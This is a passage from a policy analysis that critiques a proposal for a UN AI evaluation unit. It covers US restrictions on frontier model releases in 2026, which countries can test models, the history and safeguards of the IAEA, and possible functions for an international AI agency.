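Accascina's summary is mostly accurate but was out of date when PassBlue published his essay on 6 July. He does not mention that Fable 5 had been available worldwide again since 1 July. His complaint still applied to Mythos 5, since on 30 June Anthropic was negotiating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

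Accascina attributes both the suspension and the selective release to the White House. This is a fair guess about who had the authority, because Lutnick signed the order of 12 June and the letter of 26 June, and senior officials from across the administration took part in the talks. Calling Project Glasswing a "private entity" is less accurate, because it is a programme that one company runs, and its members had no say over anyone else's access. Glasswing is also a slightly weak example of power concentrating in Washington, because Anthropic had been extending it to organisations abroad. The American government reportedly objected to one foreign partner, a South Korean telecommunications company, because of its links to China.

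Accascina's more important slip is to describe Mythos 5 as a "frontier-safety technology". Access to a powerful tool for finding software flaws helps a country protect itself, but it does not assure the country that the tool is safe. By conflating the two, he makes a dispute about who could use a model look like evidence about who benefits from its testing.

Accascina is more convincing in his broader claim that governing arrangements were forming between laboratories and their host governments. Anthropic ended the dispute by deepening its ties with one government, the United States. Lutnick's letter noted that the company had committed to work with the United States on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic said it hoped this might be "the beginnings of a template" for global coordination, but nobody outside the United States had helped to write it.

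### Licensing without published rules

Conner argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these steps amount to licensing in practice. His best evidence is OpenAI's handling of its new GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it limited the model to a few partners at the government's request, and it waited until 8 July for what Axios called a green light. OpenAI had received no order, and Conner argues that it did not need one after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

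"Licensing in practice" is a reasonable description of what the companies face. The letter of 12 June was literally a licence requirement, though it applied only to exports and to one company, and its effect on OpenAI suggests that the industry took it as a general warning. The term is open to question because the executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, the government reportedly had no plans in June for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and a licensing system normally has a published standard and a way to apply.

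Other countries can rely on US clearance of a model much less than they could on an ordinary licence. Foreign governments can read a drug regulator's published standard and decide whether its approval is good enough for them. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the legal group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. Without the framework, a health minister in another country who hears that Washington has cleared a model cannot tell which tests it passed, if any.

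Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, that it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose its early access to American models, and a UN unit like the one Accascina proposes would need the US government's permission even if a laboratory was happy to invite it in.

### What the other 191 countries lack

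Accascina counts two countries with assurance and 191 without. Whether that count is right depends on which benefit he means. A government could want to know a test's result, request its own test, or use the model.

A test report on a public website is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept out. People in Lagos could learn as much from AISI's July tests as people in London. The improvements that follow from testing also spread, since companies mostly sell the same model everywhere. When Anthropic trained its new filter to satisfy the American government, Fable 5's users in every country got it, even though it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Users outside the United States got the filter and this drawback without their own governments having a say, which seems to me a stronger grievance than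 the one in the essay.

Only officials and companies see the results of the classified benchmark and most of CAISI's evaluations, so the tests reassure no one else, and ordinary Americans are no better informed than people elsewhere. The American government did not treat the testing of Fable 5 as enough, given that it pulled the model three days after launch. If Accascina only wanted people to know the results, AISI and CAISI could provide much of that information by publishing more, and the UN would not have to test anything.

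Far fewer countries can request a test. Peru's health ministry might want to know whether a model gives safe medical advice in Quechua, or how it behaves when connected to the country's hospital records, but AISI and CAISI choose their tests for their own governments' reasons. NIST says that CAISI's agreements also help officials understand the state of international AI competition, a purpose unlikely to reassure a rival country. Some work does cover other languages. AISI, for example, published a benchmark in June covering five of them, but it measures how AI systems respond when users ask what they are, and Peru could not choose the subject or the languages.

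Peru could test the model itself after release, as AISI did with public models in 2024, and it could examine an open-weight model as closely as its staff and computers allowed. But it could not get a closed model weeks before release with the protections removed, or ask the developer to fix a problem before Peruvians started using it. Accascina's figure of two is roughly right for this kind of early access. A multilateral evaluator would add most by testing models before release, provided that its members could influence what it tested. If it only repeated the British and American tests, Peru would get a second set of results from tests it had not chosen.

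Helping to test a model does not guarantee a country access to it. Nobody had access to Fable 5 for two weeks in June, and on 26 June only selected American institutions could use Mythos 5. Britain had helped to test Fable 5's protections, but its people were cut off along with everyone else. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the episode showed the danger of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* discusses it under the heading of "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to keep using AI whatever another government decides. Accascina's evaluation unit would not help with this, because Washington could still forbid the export of a model that the unit had certified as safe.

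### Testers beyond AISI and CAISI

The European Union is the clearest exception to Accascina's count. Since 2 August 2026, about a month after he wrote, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models, evaluate them itself or through independent experts, and restrict their sale or order companies to withdraw them from the European market. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers. The law covers 27 countries, so the number without a tester of their own falls from 191 to 164.

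These powers mainly cover models on the European market, and a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases one. Peru may benefit if a company changes its model everywhere to satisfy the Commission. But the company might hold the model back from Europe and sell it elsewhere, and the Commission has no duty to investigate a danger that worries only Peruvians.

National institutes also work together. The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including Kenya and Singapore. AISI reports that it signed a memorandum with its American counterpart and started joint testing. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. Germany decided in June to establish its own institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Members can share methods and save each other work, but they cannot pass on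 access that a company has given to only one of them, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from sharing the results. Most countries have no institute, and so no evaluators to take part.

Private evaluators such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, can work across borders, and anyone can read what they publish. Private evaluators were also among the organisations that tested Fable 5's protections, though Anthropic does not name them. In principle, Peru could hire such a group to test a model in Quechua. The company that made the model would still decide whether to provide anything beyond the public version, and companies typically limit outside evaluators' access, information and time. METR has no legal right to enter a laboratory, so its independence depends on whether it will publish unwelcome findings and whether the company will invite it back.

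Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law, SB 315, makes outside scrutiny mandatory, unlike the British and American agreements. It may not last in its present form. OpenAI has proposed writing the Illinois law and similar ones from California and New York into federal law and then overriding state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit could also miss a model that a company trains and releases between audits. Foreign governments could read whatever the auditors publish, but the auditors would be bound by Illinois law, so a country such as Peru could not require them to add Quechua to their tests.

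## How the IAEA was founded and how its inspections work

Accascina's argument relies heavily on the IAEA, both as a working model and as evidence that rival powers can agree. He writes in PassBlue that Washington and Moscow got from deadlock in 1953 to an agency in 1957 because both had concluded that "mutual visibility was preferable to mutual opacity". His dates are right, but his explanation is mostly wrong. Neither power let the new agency see its weapons programme, and the inspections he admires came from later agreements that mainly bind other countries.

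### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to bring nuclear energy under international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The UN General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and keep the technology peaceful. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* covers these talks in detail. Fischer later helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and worked at the agency for more than twenty years, and he is franker about its failures than one might expect in a book the agency published itself.

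An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported in March 1946 that inspection alone could not keep the world safe if national governments were otherwise free to do as they liked with atomic energy. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that made significant amounts of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. In June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under his plan, the authority would also punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own weapons only once the system was working.

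The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries first to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and only then to discuss controls. A year later the Soviet Union proposed that all countries, including itself and the United States, report on their nuclear activities and admit international inspectors. The United States and its allies thought these controls too weak. The Commission gave up at the end of 1949, the year of the first Soviet bomb test.

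Well before 1953, both the Baruch Plan and the Soviet proposal of 1947 called for letting outsiders into American and Soviet nuclear plants, but the two governments could not agree on such access. Fischer doubts that Stalin would ever have accepted Baruch's terms, since within days of Hiroshima he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

### From Eisenhower's speech to the Statute

By 1953 American policymakers had given up on nuclear disarmament for the time being, because it seemed too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of weapons or fissile material. Britain had tested a bomb too, and American companies feared losing civilian nuclear markets to the British and Canadians. President Eisenhower, who took office that January, wanted something less ambitious that could start soon.

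Eisenhower presented his plan to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". Governments would contribute uranium and fissile material to a bank run by an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would gradually shrink the American and Soviet stockpiles until neither country had enough for a decisive surprise attack. He saw it as an advantage that countries could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of attempting worldwide inspection. This fits badly with Accascina's account, because Eisenhower was proposing a way for the two powers to cooperate before they had agreed to inspect each other's programmes.

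The Soviet Union was dismissive at first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread weapons material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, recalled having to tell his own Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technical point better than the Secretary did. When the Soviets later asked how the United States would prevent the material from spreading, Smith and his colleagues could only answer that "ways could be found".

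On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Early the next year it began drafting a Statute in Washington with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. The last five were included as producers of uranium, which was still scarce. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. It entered the drafting group in February 1956 with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and within eight weeks the twelve countries had a text very close to the final one. A conference of 82 states opened in New York that September and approved the Statute on 23 October. It came into force on 29 July 1957.

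The United States began with a group of friendly countries, without waiting to persuade the Soviet Union, which joined once it was clear that the agency would exist anyway. Accascina could have given this sequence more attention.

### A treaty of its own

The IAEA is part of the UN system, but its authority comes from its own treaty, the IAEA Statute. The General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea of the agency in December 1954 but did not create it as one of its organs. The states concerned wrote the Statute at a founding conference, for which the UN provided the rooms. Before the Statute could take effect, 18 states had to ratify it, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

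The IAEA has its own members, budget and governing bodies, and a separate agreement links it to the UN. It reports every year to the General Assembly, and it must notify the Security Council when its work raises questions of international peace and security. The Assembly can send it resolutions and ask what it did about them, but cannot amend the IAEA's Statute. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the agency's General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of its member states.

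The Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, holds most of the power and decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The outgoing Board gives ten seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, under a formula India devised in 1956. These countries therefore always take part in the Board's decisions, which is one reason they could accept the agency but also a reason to doubt that it would ever be hard on them.

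Joining the agency does not oblige a country to admit inspectors. Fischer points out that a new member's only legal duty is to pay its share of the costs. Safeguards apply when a country receives nuclear help through the agency, when the parties to a deal between countries ask for them, or when a country asks for them itself. The agency needs a further agreement with a country to gain wider inspection rights.

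Accascina writes that the UN "has done this level of technical work before", but he does not address this difference. The Assembly could set up his evaluation unit through UN80, as it set up the Panel, but it could not give the unit the right to enter anyone's premises.

### What Washington and Moscow wanted

The American government had several aims for the IAEA, and using it to see inside Soviet weapons plants was not a prominent one. Eisenhower hoped to press the Soviet Union to give up a significant quantity of its fissile material, according to Davenport (2022) in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's book on the IAEA. His officials also believed that nuclear technology would spread whatever they did, so they preferred to lead the process and attach conditions. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was another motive. Senator John Pastore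 warned that if the Soviets were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". By the end of 1959, the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

Soviet motives are harder to establish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an American account from the time, said Moscow changed its position because the idea of an atomic pool had become so popular around the world. That explanation is plausible, though it flattered the Americans. Stalin's death in March 1953 had also made negotiation easier, and the Soviet Union was soon offering research reactors to friendly countries. In the talks, Soviet delegates generally tried to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget, and they wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This suggests that Moscow was not seeking a way to inspect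 American plants.

Eisenhower made a serious offer of mutual visibility separately from the plan for an atomic agency. In July 1955, the same week the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks on the Statute, he proposed that the two countries allow flights over each other's territory to guard against surprise attack. The Soviet Union refused. It was willing to help found an atomic agency but rejected inspection of its own military sites, which is close to the opposite of what Accascina describes.

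The bank of fissile material was the only part of the plan that might have affected the American and Soviet arsenals, and it failed. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer judges that for nearly forty years the agency was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race".

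Some secrecy lifted in these years. In August 1955 the UN brought about 1,500 delegates to Geneva for a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where Soviet scientists met Western colleagues for the first time since the war. France even published its method for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. But the openness was about civilian science, and the conference took place two years before the IAEA was founded.

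The United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in inspection about a decade later than Accascina says. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with France already armed and China about to be, both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Their views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. It would be more accurate to say that the two powers came to prefer visibility into everyone else's nuclear programmes.

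### The offer of nuclear technology

Most other governments were interested in what the agency might give them. In the mid-1950s many people expected nuclear power to bring quick prosperity, and the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The agency's first objective under its Statute is to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and its second is to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose.

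Davenport calls this a carrot-and-stick approach, in which controlling the use of nuclear technology required offering access to it. Roehrlich goes further and argues that promoting the technology helped the agency succeed. In RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-24*, a scholarly exchange about her book, one contributor who had read it as Russian troops were seizing Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2022 wondered whether the argument still held.

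Some countries, including India, strongly objected to the safeguards that were part of the bargain. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, complained at the 1956 conference that safeguards on plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. India also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor called CIRUS. It later used plutonium from CIRUS in the device it exploded on 18 May 1974. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, recounts that two IAEA inspectors were visiting India at the time and learned of the test from the newspapers. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspectors had no right to examine the reactor. Reyes also reports Roehrlich's finding that countries which received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons.

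### How the inspectors got their powers

Accascina writes that the architecture for the next seventy years was set between 1953 and 1957. He is right about the Board, the link to the Security Council and the basic idea of international inspectors. But Fischer, in *Looking back*, an article for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, recalls that in 1957 the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Countries that sold nuclear equipment mostly did their own checks or none at all. The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

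Those early safeguards covered individual plants or fuel deliveries, so a country could have one reactor that was inspected and another that was not. Most countries closed that gap by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.

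Diplomats at a disarmament committee in Geneva, not the agency, negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the agency important. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the committee. A committee in Vienna then drafted a model for the agreements that each country would sign with the agency. Specialists know the model by its document number, INFCIRC/153, and call an agreement based on it a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

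"Comprehensive" refers to the material that safeguards cover, but inspectors' access is fairly narrow. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to an agency project, but in the INFCIRC/153 negotiations, governments worried about cost and industrial espionage and limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. Some European states had even wanted to inspect themselves. Davenport notes that the committee never defined verification and required countries to share only the minimum information the agency needed.

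Iraq exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It had joined the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The programme's extent became known only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In response, the agency's members agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's safeguards agreement. A country that signs one tells the agency much more about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material.

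The protocol is voluntary, and several countries have refused it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that the agency's own head of safeguards has conceded that it cannot guarantee finding every hidden site, even where the protocol applies. In Accascina's "short window", governments therefore created an agency that they could strengthen later, and it took a treaty, a war and about forty years to give it its current powers.

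### The five nuclear-weapon states

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are not obliged to admit inspectors, but each has a voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA. The government lists civilian plants that the agency may inspect, and the agency picks some of them. The government can remove a plant from the list, and it never lists military sites.

The legal basis for these offers is a clause that lets the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's activities at that state's request. Thailand proposed it at the 1956 conference, apparently at American prompting. Fischer remembers that cynical delegates thought it naive, since no sensible government would request inspections of itself. The clause later supported safeguards under the NPT. After the Cold War, the United States placed some surplus military material under IAEA supervision to show that the material would not be returned to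 weapons. This was a modest form of the visibility Accascina has in mind, but it came more than thirty years later than he says.

Accascina writes that safeguards give the IAEA a standing presence in countries that signed the NPT. This describes Japan or Brazil much better than the United States or China, which host nearly all frontier AI development. An AI agency that closely copied the IAEA would therefore have its strongest inspection rights in countries that make no frontier models.

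### Safeguards, step by step

The inspectors' basic job is to find out whether nuclear material is missing. They do not have to prove that someone is building a bomb or say who took the material. This job is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract plutonium that a country could use in weapons.

The government first declares to the IAEA how a plant is designed and what nuclear material it holds. Inspectors check the design, partly to make sure they can measure the material going in and out. The operator records every delivery, removal and loss, and the national authorities send regular reports to the IAEA.

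The agency then treats these records as an auditor would treat a company's accounts. This is called material accountancy. At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator measures everything in the plant and compares it with what the books imply should be there:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should end with 550 kg. If the operator finds 547 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Theft is one possible cause, but more common ones are powder stuck to equipment, scrap that is hard to measure, and the slight inaccuracy of every instrument.

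Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a facility between visits. A seal on a tank shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a storage pool records whether anyone has moved the fuel. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes both as useful supplements that cannot replace good accounts of the nuclear material. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover them all.

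During an inspection, agency staff compare the records with what is physically there. They count containers, weigh some of them, take samples and examine the seals. State officials may accompany them but must not delay the work. Trade secrets are a recurring source of friction. In 2004 Brazil, which had no weapons programme, at first kept inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, with large parts of it hidden behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the agency reached an agreement later that year.

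If inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, they report this to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that breaking a safeguards agreement under the NPT also violates the treaty itself.

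The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend a country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them, a power Baruch had wanted to abolish.

### How much plutonium could go missing

The IAEA bases its detection goals on the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If somebody takes 8 kg of separated plutonium all at once, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month.

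Detecting missing plutonium is very difficult at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1%, the error is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Somebody could remove enough plutonium for a bomb, and the loss would fall within the normal uncertainty of the accounts.

These figures are realistic for Japan's Rokkasho plant at full design capacity. Lyman, a nuclear security specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through the plant in a year. The IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for reprocessing plants was 1% in both 1990 and 2001, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

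The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If they raised the alarm at every small discrepancy, they would constantly accuse innocent operators, so the agency's expert advisers wanted a false alarm rate of no more than 5% and a detection rate of 90 to 95%. If the 80 kg is treated as one standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter, then keeping false alarms to 5% means raising the alarm only at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, a real loss would have to be twice that size, 3.29 standard deviations or about 263 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors would have about a 6% chance of catching a loss of 8 kg, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

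Marvin Miller of MIT published a very similar result for Rokkasho in 1990, 246 kg, which implies that he assumed a slightly smaller flow of about 7,500 kg a year. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its goal at such plants and for a time used a relaxed standard based on what its instruments could detect. Lyman suspects that the agency later dropped this standard partly because the numbers were embarrassing.

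Drawing up the accounts more often would help. In a week the plant would handle about 154 kg, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg, so a sudden theft of 8 kg should stand out. But a full stocktaking takes about a week and interrupts production. Operators therefore rely on less accurate instruments that estimate the material while it is still in the pipes. A thief could also avoid detection by taking a little at a time.

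This problem arose at a plant in Tokaimura, Japan, that turned plutonium into reactor fuel. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but the plant's instruments could not measure it well enough for the IAEA to rule out the loss of enough for a bomb. The agency wanted the equipment cut open, and the operator resisted. The operator relented only after a campaign group made the dispute public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to below 10 kg.

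The Japanese government has replied to such criticism that seals and surveillance supplement the accounts. CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, answers in *Data* that the accounts are still the core of the system. Both points are fair. Reprocessing plants are also few. Kuperman and colleagues counted only five commercial ones in operation in 2012. At an ordinary power reactor, the plutonium is contained in large fuel assemblies, which inspectors can simply count.

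### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was the clearest failure of safeguards. Inspectors checked the sites that Iraq had declared and had no practical way to look for undeclared ones. Even perfect accounts at the declared sites would not have revealed the undeclared programme.

Safeguards initially worked as intended in North Korea, where inspectors found physical evidence that the government had made a false declaration. The country admitted inspectors under its NPT agreement in 1992, soon after the agency had begun to tighten its methods in response to Iraq. Laboratory analysis of their samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council in 1993.

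The IAEA's inspectors could not make North Korea comply. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can also easily lose access. In October 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, was still trying to restore inspections in Iran, a member of the NPT, according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Highlights Iran, Syria And Ukraine As Key Global Tests*. An inspectorate can usefully alert the world to a problem, but the response depends on other governments.

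### Safety standards

The IAEA's work on nuclear safety, which is meant to prevent accidents and protect people from radiation, is separate from safeguards. Under the IAEA Statute, its safety standards bind the agency's own operations and projects that receive its help. They apply elsewhere only if a country requests it, so they are advisory for most of the world's reactors.

The IAEA learned of the April 1986 Chernobyl explosion three days after it happened, and then had to wait for Soviet officials to explain it. Governments afterwards adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other deal with them. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance until something went wrong, and then accepted a larger role for it.

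Accascina's evaluation unit would resemble the IAEA's safety work more than its safeguards, because it would judge whether a model is dangerous, much as a safety expert judges whether a reactor is. Governments have mostly kept the right to ignore the agency's safety advice. The standing presence inside facilities that Accascina admires comes from safeguards, whose inspectors can be satisfied with a badly run reactor as long as no nuclear material is missing.

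## What jobs an international AI agency could be given

Some people who ask for an "IAEA for AI" want a body that tests models when companies invite it, and others want one that could forbid companies to train them. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisers recommended asking which functions AI governance needs before arguing about which institution to copy. An international agency could have at least five jobs: assessing evidence, evaluating models, certifying countries or companies, verifying compliance with an agreement, and licensing or forbidding development. Accascina wants to start with evaluation, although the IAEA, which he takes as his model, is best known for verification.

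### Five jobs

Assessing evidence means reading the available research and reporting the findings to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. A body with this job needs experts, published studies and governments willing to set it up, but it doesn't need legal power over companies or their consent. The UN's AI Panel already has this job.

To evaluate a model, an agency has to test it, which requires computers, skilled staff and access to the model, preferably before release and with some protections removed. A contract with the company can provide the legal authority, provided the company's government does not object. The World Health Organization (WHO) does similar work on medicines. When a manufacturer applies for prequalification, the WHO reviews its data and inspects its factories. An evaluation by itself only describes the model, such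 as how much it helps a beginner plan a cyberattack, and someone else has to decide how much help is acceptable.

Certification requires that decision in advance, in the form of a standard, and the certifier then declares who meets it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, whose certified wood can fetch a higher price because buyers trust where it came from. An agency can also certify countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports. The auditors need each government to open its regulator's records to them. If a country falls short, other governments can bar its planes from their airspace, but ICAO itself does not punish it.

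Verification means checking whether someone is keeping a promise. The IAEA does this under safeguards agreements, and the United Nations counts 182 states with comprehensive ones. Inspectors may have to enter places where their hosts don't want them, and return after relations have soured, so they need a legal right of access, which governments normally grant by treaty. Countries can also inspect each other without an international agency, as American and Russian inspectors did when they checked each other's arsenals under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

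Licensing means deciding what anyone may build. Governments license reactors and medicines at home but rarely give that power to an international body. One exception is the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Governments could agree to that partly because none of them owned the area. AI laboratories are all located within countries, whose governments would have to give up some of their authority over a very valuable industry. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required governments to give up similar authority over nuclear plants, and it was never adopted.

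### OpenAI and Guterres in 2023

One of the best-known calls for an AI version of the IAEA came from OpenAI, which such an agency would inspect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. The agency would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them.

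This combines evaluation and verification with a good part of licensing, and it goes well beyond the powers of the real IAEA, which cannot restrict a reactor's use on safety grounds. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. But they wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit. They did not say where the threshold should be, though its level would determine whether the agency had any models to oversee.

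OpenAI proposed that companies first voluntarily adopt some of the rules the agency might later impose, and that individual countries then make them law. Some of this has happened, though the international authority has not been created. OpenAI agreed to testing by the American government in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models.

Guterres took up the idea within weeks. In June 2023 he told reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported his caveat that only member states could create one.

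By July, Guterres (2023) had become less specific. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants, ICAO audits aviation regulators and the IPCC summarises science, so he was supporting an agency without choosing its job, although he did say it should administer whatever monitoring arrangements governments agreed on. He also warned that AI differs from nuclear material because powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field. As a first step, he appointed the advisory body that wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*.

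### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

Under its terms of reference, the advisory body had to consider a new international agency. It concluded in September 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The second conclusion was a political judgement, which could change without any new discovery about AI. The body also wanted proposals that governments could realistically carry out within a year, which ruled out anything that needed a treaty.

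They made recommendations that included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. Governments created the panel and the dialogue in 2025. The closest existing body to the proposed AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the technology envoy's office in January 2025 and coordinates digital policy in general.

The advisers doubted that the nuclear comparison was very useful. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of what it requires. AI is vaguely defined and has many uses, and its most powerful capabilities are spread across companies and countries. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the United Nations report expects weaponised AI to be neither. This is a good argument about the use of AI, since a criminal can copy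 a model or rent access to one, but it is less convincing about training frontier models, which takes thousands of expensive chips.

The advisers suggested that governments might reconsider an agency if there were a prospect of uncontrollable AI, if nobody could trace deployed systems back to a responsible person, company or state, or if superintelligence seemed to be emerging. They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear. Their list of possible functions for an agency includes setting safety standards, investigating incidents and verifying compliance with international obligations, but not licensing.

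The break-in at Hugging Face arguably met the first of these conditions. But "prospect" is a vague word, and the advisers gave no procedure for applying it. They left member states to decide whether to begin a formal process. In November 2026, Guterres reopened the question his advisers had set aside by asking for independent oversight within a year, but he too left open what the overseer would do.

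### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

In 2023, Trager and colleagues published the most developed alternative to an IAEA for AI. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, and leave national regulators to supervise companies. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expected progress on military AI to be much slower.

The organisation would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would write these into law and enforce them on its own companies. The organisation would then audit each country to check whether the rules existed and worked in practice. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, already does this without a treaty. It assesses countries against 11 outcomes and publicly lists those with weak controls.

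Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and they could refuse to sell it advanced chips. In a stricter version of the proposal, a country must adopt these restrictions to get its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a rule-breaker because each would prefer another to bear the cost, but here a government that failed to enforce the rules would risk its own access to markets. Such an agreement would be harder to start, however, and it might collapse if one or two large markets left.

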